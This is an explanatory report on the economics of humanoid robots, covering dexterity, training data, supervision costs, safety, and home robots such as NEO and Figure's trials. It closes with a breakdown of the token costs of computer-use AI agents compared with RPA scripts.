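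People get much of their skill from touch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a demonstration of this at Umeå University in Sweden (Brooks, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, September 2025). A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm.

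A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to the faint vibration of an object starting to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip in time. A robot that relies on cameras can react only once the slip is visible. It can avoid drops by squeezing harder and moving more slowly, but squeezing damages soft goods and slow movement reduces output.

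Brooks argues that robots will not become dexterous by learning from video, because video leaves out the most important information, which is touch. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, and nobody has a good way to record, store and replay touch. Supporters of learning from video point out that speech recognition, image labelling and language models improved enormously once engineers trained large neural networks on large amounts of data. Brooks replies that in each case the engineers already had a good way to capture the relevant data. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs.

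Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2025 that the problem was "a few-years-away", Scientific American reports. Both men have a commercial interest, because Nvidia sells computers for humanoids and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with them.

One reader of the essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch holds down a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity would not be enough for factory work. Another reader argued that robots could make up for missing touch with other sensors, such as accelerometers or ultrasound. Brooks did not dispute this, because he was criticizing training on ordinary video alone.

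The best objection came from a reader who argued that enough video might make up for missing touch, just as language models mastered language from text alone. Sceptics had thought that impossible without experience of the things words refer to. But the reader also noted that language models had an internet's worth of text to learn from, and no comparable collection exists for skilled movement.

Later results have not settled the argument, partly because the companies Brooks criticised have changed their methods. He wrote that Figure and Tesla were relying entirely on video. Figure's newer system combines vision with touch and a sense of the robot's own position, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. Tesla now wants its robots to practise tasks as well as watch them. Figure's success at sorting parcels therefore doesn't show that video is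 enough. Sorting parcels also doesn't test fine force control, because putting a parcel on a conveyor takes much less of it than lighting a match.

Hands remain a problem for the makers too. In January 2026, a person still had to swap the Walker's hand when the robot changed tasks. Tesla's executives said in October 2026 that most of Optimus's electrical and mechanical design was stabilizing but the hand was still the hardest part, according to 易's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026).

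Not every job needs a human-like hand. Most industrial robots use a gripper with two parallel fingers or a suction cup, and either is good enough for many boxes and parcels. Brooks's argument matters most for assembly, packing mixed goods and other jobs in which a humanoid is supposed to replace a person without changes to the work.

### Why training data is scarce

Many humanoids now use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, so it can recognise a tote and interpret "put the tote on the conveyor". The model takes in the latest camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a short series of movements, often covering about a second or less. The robot carries out some or all of them, takes new images and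 repeats the process.

Developers teach the model which movements to make by showing it recordings of successful work. A person usually controls the robot by teleoperation while a computer stores the images and joint positions. The model then learns to predict what the person did at each moment. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, describes developers recording a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times. He says these data are limited because operators can't feel forces at the robot's wrists, have little control over individual fingers and work to a precision of about 1 to 3 centimetres. That precision is enough for folding a towel but far too coarse for threading a needle.

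Wages and the price of the robot give a rough cost for this data. An operator who costs $30.50 an hour and uses a $12,300 Unitree G1 produces an hour of recordings for about $32, if the robot lasts five years and works one shift a day. With a purchased Digit, the same hour costs about $70. With a G1 and a Chinese wage of $5 an hour, it costs about $6. These figures leave out failed attempts, time spent resetting the scene, and labelling. Labelling can be expensive because, according to Jiao, people have to describe objects and their 3D positions and line up the data from different sensors.

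Three hundred 30-second recordings, enough to teach a robot one simple task, take two and a half hours and cost about $80 to $175 in operator and robot time. But a robot trained on one kind of box on one kind of shelf may fail with a different box or shelf. To work in many places, it needs recordings of many objects, rooms and mistakes.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in a 2025 *Science Robotics* article that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Much less data is available for training robots, and he called the difference a 100,000-year data gap.

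A hundred thousand years is about 876 million hours. Recording that much teleoperation at $6 to $32 an hour would cost roughly $5 billion to $28 billion. Tesla expects to spend about $20 billion on capital investment in 2026, so the largest companies could afford a project of this size. It is less certain that an hour of recorded robot movement would teach a model as much as text that takes an hour to read. Buying more hours of the same few tasks would add little.

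Working robots could also supply data, but PwC's *2026年智能机器人产业发展白皮书* (2026) says the main bottleneck for Chinese makers' models is the difficulty of feeding data back into training. Robots need experience at customers' sites to become useful, but customers have little reason to install them before then.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Is robotics the next frontier for AI* argues that simulation is starting to overcome the shortage of training data, because robots can practise a movement millions of times in a virtual environment. The group's November 2026 forecast still lists training data among the limits on wide use, according to 钛媒体's *摩根大通：到2030年美国人形机器人产量将达30万至40万台*. Simulation works well for walking, which mainly involves the robot's own weight and a hard floor. Robots most need practice with cloth, cables and slippery packaging, but these are harder to simulate accurately. Jiao adds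 that the computing is expensive.

### Learning from practice

A robot that only copies people also has trouble becoming faster or more reliable than them. Physical Intelligence, a US company that develops models for controlling robots, tested a way to overcome this problem in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). Its robots, which had two arms and simple grippers but not humanoid bodies, folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso.

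The robots first learned from human demonstrations. They then tried the tasks on their own, and people took over by teleoperation to correct some of their mistakes. A second model learned to estimate how close each attempt was to success. The researchers used these estimates to label movements as helpful or unhelpful, then retrained the model controlling the robots on the demonstrations, attempts and corrections. They could then instruct it to produce helpful movements.

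On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. The researchers compared the robots with versions trained without this method, not with people, so the results don't show how the robots' output compares with a person's. But they suggest that a slow robot can improve a great deal without new hardware. A gain of that size would take a humanoid from 40% of a person's output to 80%, the level UBTech hopes to reach.

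Tesla plans to use practice on a much larger scale. Elon Musk said in October 2026 that the company first had to build 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots, which would then learn by repeating tasks in what he called the Optimus Academy. If 20,000 robots each practiced 120 hours a week, they would take about seven years to gather 876 million hours of experience. Practice may need far fewer hours than copying, because a robot can concentrate on whatever it does badly. But Tesla would have to pay for thousands of robots before they did any useful work.

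General-purpose AI models are also moving into robot control. 中财网's *优必选发布Walker S3 工业人形机器人 加速具身智能商业化* (2026) summarises notes from analysts who credit Google, Nvidia and others with breakthroughs in late 2026 and compare the moment to the arrival of ChatGPT, but it gives no success rates or speeds. UBTech's Walker S3, launched in November 2026, uses a vision-language-action model in place of most custom programming. 文少's *优必选发布 Walker S3 人形机器人，三大能力全面升级* (2026) reports that this makes adapting the robot to a new task more than 50% more efficient. That would reduce the engineering cost of each installation, but the figure doesn't measure how much the robot produces once it is working.

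### Small errors and the cost of supervision

A robot can be very good at each step of a job and still fail often, because most jobs have many steps. If a task has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it completes the whole task about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). With 20 steps, that falls to about 82%. To finish a ten-step task 98% of the time, it has to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

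A robot fails much less often if it can notice a mistake and try again. Suppose it detects every failed step and gets one more attempt, with the same 99% chance of success. It then fails at a step only once in 10,000 times and completes the ten-step task 99.9% of the time. This works only if the first failure does no damage. The robot can try again after a box slips back onto the shelf, but not after it drops a jar and breaks it.

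When the robot can't recover, a person has to intervene. A robot that handles 100 totes an hour with a success rate of 98% needs two interventions an hour. If each takes five minutes, the robot uses ten minutes of somebody's time every hour, so one person can serve at most six robots. At $30.50 an hour for labor, this adds about $5 to the cost of each hour the robot works.

| Success rate | Interventions per hour | Help needed per hour | Most robots one person can serve | Added cost per robot-hour |
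|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 25 minutes | 2.4 | $12.71 |
| 98% | 2 | 10 minutes | 6 | $5.08 |
| 99% | 1 | 5 minutes | 12 | $2.54 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 30 seconds | 120 | $0.25 |

In practice, no site would reach the limit of six robots per person. Robots fail at unpredictable times, so two will sometimes stop at once and one will have to wait. A supervisor needs spare time to keep those waits short. With four robots per person, the added cost is about $7.60 an hour.

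The robot also loses working time. If it stands still for ten minutes in every hour, it has to move a tote every 30 seconds instead of every 36 to reach its 100 totes an hour. If it is already working at top speed, it moves fewer totes.

A tote-handling robot with five-minute interventions would need a success rate of about 99.7% to match Waymo's ratio of one remote worker to 43 cars, even without allowing for waiting. Improving from 98% to 99.7% means making about one-seventh as many mistakes.

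UBTech's Jiao said in August that no company had deployed fully autonomous, reliable and long-running humanoids on a large scale. He thought there was little point in discussing prices or returns until one had. Musk said Tesla still had to solve problems with AI, reliability and service life before it could deliver Optimus to other companies, which he expected to happen around the end of 2027.

### Batteries and worn-out hands

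Battery life limits humanoids less than it used to. Digit v4 works for two hours for every hour it charges, or 16 hours a day. Digit v5 works for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes* (2026). That allows almost 22 hours of work a day.

Agility's payback calculation depends on this change. It assumes 120 hours of work a week, but Digit v4 could work at most 112, or 16 hours a day for seven days.

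UBTech replaces the battery instead of waiting for it to charge. The Walker S2 can swap its own in about three minutes, according to Robotics 24/7's *UBTECH Robotics’ Walker S2 humanoid robot offers autonomous battery swap capabilities*. DoNews' *优必选发布工业人形机器人Walker S3* reports that the newer Walker S3 runs for eight hours per charge, with a 30-second swap and a battery life of 3,000 cycles. A 30-second swap every eight hours would barely affect the robot's output, and the battery would last 24,000 working hours, or nearly four years of 120-hour weeks.

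Wear is a more serious limit, especially in the hands. UBTech has tested the Walker S2's hand to more than 80,000 operations, according to ITBear's *柳州优必选超级智慧工厂投产，Walker S2工业人形机器人开启智造新篇* (2026). If an operation means one grasp, a robot that handles 100 boxes an hour would reach 80,000 in 800 hours, which is 20 weeks at 40 hours a week or less than seven weeks at 120. At Figure's parcel-sorting speed, it would take about 63 hours. The hand may last much longer than the test, but a year of 120-hour weeks at 100 boxes an hour would require about 624,000 grasps, nearly eight times the tested number.

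Brooks writes that nobody has yet built jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industrial use. Joints elsewhere in the body wear too. Mizuho Bank's *China Business Quarterly* (2026) reports that the reliability of Chinese-made parts is still a problem and that Japanese parts have the advantage where durability matters. A cheaper gearbox can therefore cost more overall if it stops the robot more often.

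### Falls and safety standards

An emergency stop on an ordinary factory arm cuts the power, and brakes hold the joints still. But cutting the power to a two-legged robot can make it fall on someone nearby. Safety rules that treat "switched off" as safe are therefore not enough for a walking humanoid.

Full-size robots are much more dangerous than the small ones that people crowd around at exhibitions. Brooks points out that doubling a robot's length, width and height makes it eight times as heavy. Its weight also falls from twice the height, so it hits the ground with about 16 times the energy. The Walker S3 weighs 59 kg and is 1.74 metres tall. If it toppled over, it would release about as much energy as a 5 kg weight dropped from ten metres. The motors can add to the danger, because a robot trying to regain its balance may swing its legs hard as it falls. Brooks advises people to stay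 at least three metres away from any full-size walking robot, and says he was once far too close to a Digit when it fell.

A new standard has to cover how such a robot can stop safely, for example by crouching or sitting down before its motors switch off, and what happens if it loses power before it can. In 2025 a committee of the International Organization for Standardization was drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. In the comments under Brooks's essay, a reader who appears to work for Agility agreed that existing standards needed to expand, and called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its fenced area. Brooks was unconvinced, noting that even wheeled robots struggle to get safety approval.

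Agility has kept roughly to that timetable so far. It plans to make Digit v5 generally available at the end of 2027, with cameras, sensors and software that detect people nearby. Le Fil Robotique reports that in one test, Agility suddenly removed the floor from under the robot, which took a corrective step and kept hold of its load. This shows that the robot can recover from one kind of stumble, but not that it will be safe when its power or computer fails.

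Working without a fence may also reduce the robot's output. A fenced robot can move at full speed all day, but one that shares an aisle with people has to slow down or stop whenever somebody comes too close. If that happened for ten minutes in every hour, the robot would lose as much working time as it does with a 2% failure rate in the tote example.

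## What would a household get for the price of a home robot?

The best-known humanoid for homes is NEO, made by the Californian company 1X. It costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. Early customers can expect a robot that opens doors and fetches things on its own but needs a remote operator for most chores.

### What NEO can do alone

1X promises in its launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), that NEO will answer the door, fetch items and turn off the lights from its first day. It also describes NEO as a personal housekeeper that folds laundry, organises shelves and tidies rooms. But on its *NEO* order page, 1X promises only "basic autonomy" on arrival and gives laundry as its example of a task that needs a remote operator.

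For chores NEO doesn't know, the owner books a session with a 1X Expert, an employee who guides the robot remotely. 1X uses the session to teach NEO the task.

When The Wall Street Journal tested NEO around its launch in October 2025, the robot was slow, made many mistakes and did nothing autonomously, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*. By contrast, 1X's *NEO* product page describes the robot as autonomous by default.

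Since then, 1X has announced an AI model that it says lets NEO attempt unfamiliar tasks by itself, and in July 2026 it showed new hands with a sense of touch. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, was impressed by the hands but thought NEO still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores. In October 2026, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as controlled by a person in a virtual-reality headset.

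This uncertainty makes renting appealing. The $499 monthly rent doesn't count towards a purchase, according to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*. Sacra's *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service* gives a minimum term of six months, so a renter spends at least about $3,000. Rent adds up to the purchase price after 40 months. A buyer who keeps NEO for five years pays the equivalent of $333 a month, before any repairs, but bears the risk that a much better robot comes out next year.

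### Privacy and the cost of operators

Early customers must agree to let remote operators guide the robot and to let 1X collect data in their homes, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a $20,000 Home Humanoid*. They can approve each session before it starts, mark rooms as off limits and have the software blur what the operator sees. These controls reduce the intrusion, but the operator still has to see whatever the robot is handling, such as laundry. In addition to the price, customers give 1X recordings of their homes, which the company needs for training.

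The operators are a large expense for 1X. Particle.news reports that they work in the United States, so suppose each costs the company $30 an hour. The whole monthly rent would then pay for 16.6 hours of operator time, or less than four hours a week. If the robot cost 1X $10,000 to make and lasted five years, the rent left after covering that cost would pay for only about 11 hours a month.

A customer who buys NEO could cost 1X even more. An hour of remote operation a day would cost about $11,000 a year in operators' wages. If 1X doesn't charge extra for the sessions, those wages would exceed the robot's $20,000 price in under two years.

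Full-time teleoperation therefore can't be the long-term business. Each hour of robot work takes an hour of a person's time, and a slow robot gets less done in that hour than a cleaner in the room would. The costs are manageable only if each operator looks after many robots and steps in occasionally, as Waymo's remote staff do with its cars.

### How many NEOs customers have received

No credible count of deliveries to customers is available for late 2026. 1X took 10,000 preorders in the first five days, according to its April progress report, *NEO Factory* (2026), but each required only a refundable $200 deposit. The deposits total $2 million, while 10,000 sales at $20,000 would bring in $200 million, so the preorders are much better evidence of curiosity than of willingness to pay.

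According to the April report, the factory in Hayward, California, had made 17,000 motors. NEO has 75 separately controlled movements, 44 of them in its hands. If each movement needs one motor, 17,000 motors are enough for about 230 robots. 1X was giving priority to its own staff, who test the robots at home, and warned that some customers would have to wait until after 2026.

heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that the company planned its first deliveries to private customers by the end of the year. The factory can make up to 10,000 robots a year, and 1X is aiming for more than 100,000 by the end of 2027. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* argues that manufacturing is the easier problem, because no company has yet shown that a home robot can do enough varied work to justify these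 prices.

### Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes

The most detailed results for autonomous housework come from Figure, whose robots sorted parcels and worked at BMW. In September 2026 it published results from a test of Helix 2.5, an AI model that controls its Figure 03 robot. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had the robot tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, with 140 trials of each task.

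Figure had collected no data in these homes, and it checked that the toys, towels and bedding in the trial didn't appear in the data it used to teach the tasks. But it had trained a separate version of the model for each task, using data from other places, according to 박 (2026) in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*. The trial therefore tested whether the robot could do a familiar chore in a new home, not whether it could work out a new chore.

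Before learning the tasks, Helix 2.5 trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people's everyday activities. To measure how much this helped, Figure also tested a model with the same design and task training but no training on Index.

| Task | What the robot had to finish | Success with Index | Success without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | Put all 13–15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
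| Folding towels | Fold all four towels and put them in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Put two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, and spread the duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All tasks | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

(Figure's text gives the last result as 9%, but its own counts come to 8.3%.)

The robot got no credit for partial completion, so putting 13 of 14 toys in the basket counted as a failure. So did any trial in which a person had to step in for safety. The time limits were more lenient, at one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. In Figure's demonstration, the robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

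Figure ran and scored the trial itself. Its founder, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video, which can only be a selection, because the 87 successful towel trials alone would last more than seven hours at five minutes each.

Two others in robotics criticised the results, as 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, argued that a robot has learned to generalise only if it works every time in a new place, so a 44% failure rate shows that learning by imitation doesn't generalise. That standard is too strict, because the model with Index succeeded almost seven times as often as the one without it in the same homes, so it had clearly learned something useful from the recordings that carried over.

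Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, made a criticism that matters more to a buyer. He wrote that useful work takes both generalisation and reliability, and pointed to the 183 failures. Sunday's system folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%.

Sunday's 99% success rate is for attempts with one garment, while Figure's 62% is for attempts with four towels and a basket. If Figure's robot was equally likely to fail on each towel, it succeeded with about 89% of them (0.89⁴ ≈ 0.62). At Sunday's rate, a robot would finish a set of four about 96% of the time. Counting only fully completed tasks therefore explains much, but not all, of the gap.

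Figure expects more data to close the gap. It trained models on four amounts of Index data, each double the last, and their errors in predicting the robot's next movement fell steadily as the data increased. That is encouraging, but a smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee any particular increase in the number of chores finished. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or about 18 million hours a year. The supply of human recordings is therefore growing far faster than teleoperation alone would allow.

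### Coming home to a 56% success rate

If someone leaves for work and asks the robot to do all three chores, the success rates in Figure's trial imply a 0.40 × 0.62 × 0.67, or about 17%, chance that it finishes them all. It would do so less than one working day a week. On an average day it would finish one or two of the three, and the owner would have to check each room to find out which.

A parent would still be glad to find 13 of 14 toys in the basket, but other failures, such as clean towels on the floor or a broken glass, leave more work than before. A person was also there to stop the robot during the trial, but nobody could step in if it were working in an empty house. The owner could pay for remote supervision, but that would again mean paying an operator's wages and having a camera in the bedroom.

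### How many hours of chores pay the rent

For a household that already pays for cleaning, the simplest comparison is with the cleaner. Rates vary a great deal, so take $30 an hour as an assumption:

$499 ÷ $30 = 16.6 hours of acceptable work a month

That is almost four hours a week, measured by the time the cleaner would need, not the time the robot takes. If the robot fails at some of the work, it has to attempt more. The table also includes the time the owner spends cleaning up after a failure, at the same $30 an hour. This cleanup is in addition to the chore itself, which is still undone.

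| Share of work done successfully | No cleaning up | Cleaning up takes half as long as the chore | Cleaning up takes as long as the chore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.6 hours | 16.6 hours | 16.6 hours |
| 90% | 18.5 hours | 19.6 hours | 20.8 hours |
| 75% | 22.2 hours | 26.6 hours | 33.3 hours |
| 56% | 29.7 hours | 48.9 hours | 139 hours |
| 40% | 41.6 hours | 166 hours | Never |

At $20 an hour for a cleaner, all these figures rise by half. At $40, they fall by a quarter.

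If the robot succeeds at 90% of its chores, the mess left by its failures matters little. At 56% it matters a lot, because the owner spends much of the time the robot saves on fixing its failures. At 40%, a robot whose failures take as long to clean up as the chores would have taken uses up more of the owner's time than it saves, so it wouldn't be worth having even if it were free.

A household may also have too little suitable work for a robot. If making a bed, folding towels and picking up toys take a person ten minutes a day, they add up to five hours a month. A robot that always succeeded at them would save $150 worth of work a month, and one that succeeded 56% of the time would save about $84, both far below the $499 monthly rent. To be worth the rent, a home robot has to cook, clean bathrooms, do the laundry from start to finish or do other long jobs, so learning more chores is worth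 more than perfecting those three.

### Why a factory is an easier customer

Agility's plan for Digit assumes 120 hours of work a week, or 520 a month. If a household could use NEO that much, the rent would come to less than $1 an hour. At 30 hours a month, it comes to almost $17 an hour. Most homes don't have enough housework to fill 520 hours a month. NEO's battery would allow that much use, since it runs for four hours on a charge and needs about six minutes of charging for each further hour.

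Housework is also more varied than factory work. A factory can give a robot one task for months and put the parts in the same place every time. A home has dozens of short tasks, and few families would rearrange their furniture for a robot. Factories and warehouses can pay a technician to look after many robots, but a household with a broken NEO has to wait for service.

Most households also don't pay anyone to do their housework, so a robot wouldn't save them wages. A family that does its own cleaning and rents NEO spends $499 more each month and gets free time in return. Whether that is worth it depends on the family's income and how much it dislikes housework. A family that hires a cleaner for two hours a week at $30 an hour spends about $260 a month, so cancelling the cleaner wouldn't cover the rent. It might do better to keep the cleaner and buy a robot vacuum.

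Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, notes that NEO moves slowly, which matters much less in an empty house than it would in a warehouse. Few people mind if a chore takes all afternoon, but a slow robot on a production line delays every step after it.

### Older and disabled people

A home robot could be worth much more to someone who cannot do some tasks alone. Picking up a dropped phone takes a cleaner five seconds, but a robot that does it may save a person who can't bend down from waiting hours for help. This kind of help also costs more in total than cleaning. Someone who pays for two hours of help every day at $30 an hour spends about $1,800 a month, so replacing 28% of those hours would cover NEO's rent.

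Replacing paid helpers with a robot is harder than a simple cost comparison suggests. A helper who comes to assist with washing and dressing may also make the bed and clear the dishes. If the robot takes over only the bed and the dishes, the household still needs the visit and may pay the same for it.

Remote control may be more useful here than in other homes. 1X lets owners operate NEO from anywhere through an app and a virtual-reality device, so a daughter in another city could use it to bring her father a glass of water. She wouldn't charge for her time, and he might prefer to have her operate the robot rather than a stranger.

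There is little evidence yet that home robots can help older or disabled people. Helping elderly parents and people with disabilities is a long-term goal for 1X, but the company admits that it is still refining these uses, according to Abdullahi in *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*. 1X's launch statement and product pages give no results from trials with older or disabled people, and Figure's trial involved toys, towels and bedding. Reliability also matters more in these homes, because someone who needs a robot to pick things up may trip over what it drops.

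## What does it cost to have an AI agent operate a computer?

Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *cua-speedrun* that the best computer-use agents take two to four minutes and cost $0.11 to $0.71 in model fees on short desktop tasks. On a harder set of tasks, the best agent took 21 minutes and cost $8.18. Fees grow faster than the number of steps because the developer usually pays again at every step for everything the agent has already seen.

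### The working loop

The AI model has no direct connection to the computer. The developer's own program passes messages between the two, in a loop that Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes:

1. The program sends the model the instruction, a list of possible actions and a screenshot.
2. The model works out what to do next and replies with an action, such as a click at a particular point on the screen.
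3. The program performs the action on the computer.
4. The program takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model's reply contains no further action. An agent might go through them 40 times to enter one invoice.

The model can also output several actions at once, such as clicking a field, typing a number and taking a screenshot. The program performs them in order and stops if one fails.

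### Why long tasks cost disproportionately more

The model itself doesn't store earlier steps, so the program normally sends the whole history at each step. At step 10, the model receives ten screenshots, nine of which it has already processed.

Suppose a task takes 40 steps, with an instruction of 3,000 tokens, 1,500 tokens per screenshot and 200 tokens of output per step. (Anthropic puts a typical screenshot at 1,000 to 1,800 tokens.) The input is then:

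Instruction: 40 × 3,000 = 120,000 tokens

Screenshots: (1 + 2 + 3 + … + 40) × 1,500 = 820 × 1,500 = 1,230,000 tokens

Total: 1,350,000 tokens

The program takes 40 screenshots but, counting repeats, sends 820. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the task costs $4.05 for input and $0.12 for output, for a total of $4.17. Sending back the model's earlier replies, which this total excludes, would add about $0.47.

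With prompt caching, providers store the material they have already processed and charge less when the next request begins with exactly the same material. Only 63,000 of the 1.35 million input tokens are new. If the other 1,287,000 cost a tenth of the normal price, the whole task costs about $0.70.

| Steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 112,500 | $0.37 | $0.11 |
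| 20 | 375,000 | $1.19 | $0.26 |
| 40 | 1,350,000 | $4.17 | $0.70 |
| 80 | 5,100,000 | $15.54 | $2.10 |

Going from 40 steps to 80 nearly quadruples the cost without caching and triples it with caching.

### The same task at December 2026 prices

Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the leading models, and Claude Haiku 5.5 is one of the cheapest from a major company. The prices below, from Anthropic's *Pricing*, are per million tokens.

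| Model | New input | Repeated input | Output | 40 steps without caching | 40 steps with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | $3 | $0.30 | $15 | $4.17 | $0.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $11.12 | $1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.14 | $0.02 |

OpenAI charges the same as Haiku for its small model, GPT-6 Luna.

Anthropic charges a fortieth of the normal price for repeated input to Fable, instead of the usual tenth. Repeated screenshots and instructions therefore make up about a quarter of the Fable bill with caching, compared with more than half in the $3 example.

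Real bills would be somewhat higher. Anthropic charges 25% extra for input when it first stores it, which adds $0.13 for Fable in this example. Anthropic's description of the computer tools also takes up about 4,500 tokens, more than the whole instruction in the example. The number of steps is the biggest uncertainty, since a weaker model may need more of them for the same task.

### Sending less to the model

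Dropping old screenshots shortens the input but can reduce the savings from caching. The caching discount applies only up to the first change in the history, so if the program deletes an old screenshot, the model has to process everything after it again at full price. The table compares four ways of handling the 40-step task.

| Old screenshots | $3 example | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all, no caching | $4.17 | $11.12 |
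| Keep all, with caching | $0.70 | $1.08 |
| Keep only the latest three, deleting one at each step | $0.68 | $1.74 |
| Keep all for 25 steps, then delete all but the latest three | $0.55 | $1.00 |

With Fable, deleting a screenshot at each step costs 60% more than keeping them all. Anthropic suggests the schedule in the last row, which deletes them in batches. For several recent models, though, it advises developers to use a clearing feature on its servers, because if they delete screenshots themselves, they also discard the model's later reasoning. Any deletion risks removing information the agent will need later, such as a supplier's number.

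A simpler way to save money is to send smaller screenshots. Current Claude models divide an image into squares of 28 by 28 pixels and use one token for each. A screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels uses 2,691 tokens, while one of 1280 by 720 uses 1,196, less than half as many. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* recommends shrinking screenshots before sending them because clicks can miss their targets if the model sees an image at a different size from the one the program expects.

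The agent can also read the page's underlying structure, which lists its text, buttons and fields, but this isn't always cheaper than using a screenshot. Anthropic estimates that the text of an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens, which is more than a screenshot, and that the text of a long documentation page takes 25,000.

Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, tested adding the structure to the screenshots with an agent called Agent S2, on one task in each of nine applications. It cut the number of steps from 49 to 17 in the image editor GIMP, but raised them from 14 to 50, the maximum allowed, in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc. Generating the structure also took 3 to 26 seconds each time. One task per application is too few to show which programs suit the method, but with results this different, a developer should test it before relying on it.

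If the software has an API, calling it directly usually saves more than any of these methods. In tests by Bechard and colleagues, this cut the cost of a business task from $6.49 to $0.72.

### Taking fewer steps

Fewer steps mean fewer screenshots and calls to the model. When Aggarwal and colleagues restricted OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to one action per reply, its score stayed the same but the average task took 183 seconds instead of 127. Good planning also saves time. On a task of cleaning up film titles in a spreadsheet, one run of the same model took 97 seconds to enter formulas for successive rows, while another took 40 seconds by applying one formula to every row at once.

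Letting a model reason for longer can save money, even though it produces more output. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, raising the reasoning setting from low to medium cut the average cost from $1.40 to $0.59 and the average time from 492 seconds to 268. At the low setting, the model kept repeating actions that didn't work. With the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same change roughly doubled cost and time without improving the score on these tasks.

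Returning screenshots faster can also make an agent slower and more expensive. Aggarwal and colleagues built a system that returned screenshots within milliseconds of an action, compared with two to three seconds in standard systems. With the faster system, GPT-6 Astra's average time per task rose from 90 to 99 seconds, and its average cost rose from $0.53 to $0.91. Some screenshots arrived before the program had reacted to the click, so the agent had to request another.

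Discounts for slower responses are poorly suited to computer use. OpenAI takes 30% off requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight. But an agent needs the result of each step before it can start the next, so a 40-step task could take 80 hours if every request waited the full two hours.

### Using a smaller model for part of the work

A developer can use an expensive model only for the parts of a task that need one. GTA1, another agent that Abhyankar and colleagues studied, used a large model to decide what to click and a small one to locate the target on the screen. The small model accounted for less than 1% of the cost.

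Its mistakes were much more expensive. In one task, the large model correctly decided to open a list in the browser's settings, but the small one kept pointing to the row of tabs. The agent repeated this for 18 steps, which cost $8.47 and took 27 minutes. A limit on repeated actions would have stopped it much sooner.

Another option is to let the cheap model try the whole task first and give only the failures to the expensive one. If Haiku failed at half of the 40-step tasks, the average cost would be $0.02 + (0.5 × $1.08) = $0.56, about half the cost of using Fable for everything. This works only if the developer can detect failures cheaply and a failed attempt does no harm, such as entering an invoice twice.

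### Robotic process automation and saved scripts

Companies automated screen work long before AI models could do it. In robotic process automation (RPA), a developer writes a fixed sequence of clicks, keystrokes and rules, and ordinary software carries it out. Runs don't need an AI model, so each one costs little more than the computer time. But the developer has to anticipate every variation and repair the sequence when a screen changes.

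The choice between RPA and an agent depends mostly on how often the task comes up. Suppose an RPA script costs $6,000 to build and $2,000 a year to repair. Over three years, that averages $4,000 a year. Ignoring the cost of setting up the agent, the break-even points are:

Claude Fable 5.2: $4,000 ÷ $1.08 = about 3,700 runs a year, or 15 per working day

Claude Haiku 5.5: $4,000 ÷ $0.023 = about 170,000 runs a year, or 700 per working day

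The agent is cheaper than the script only below these numbers. A cheap model that does the job reliably therefore replaces scripts for much of the work that once justified writing them.

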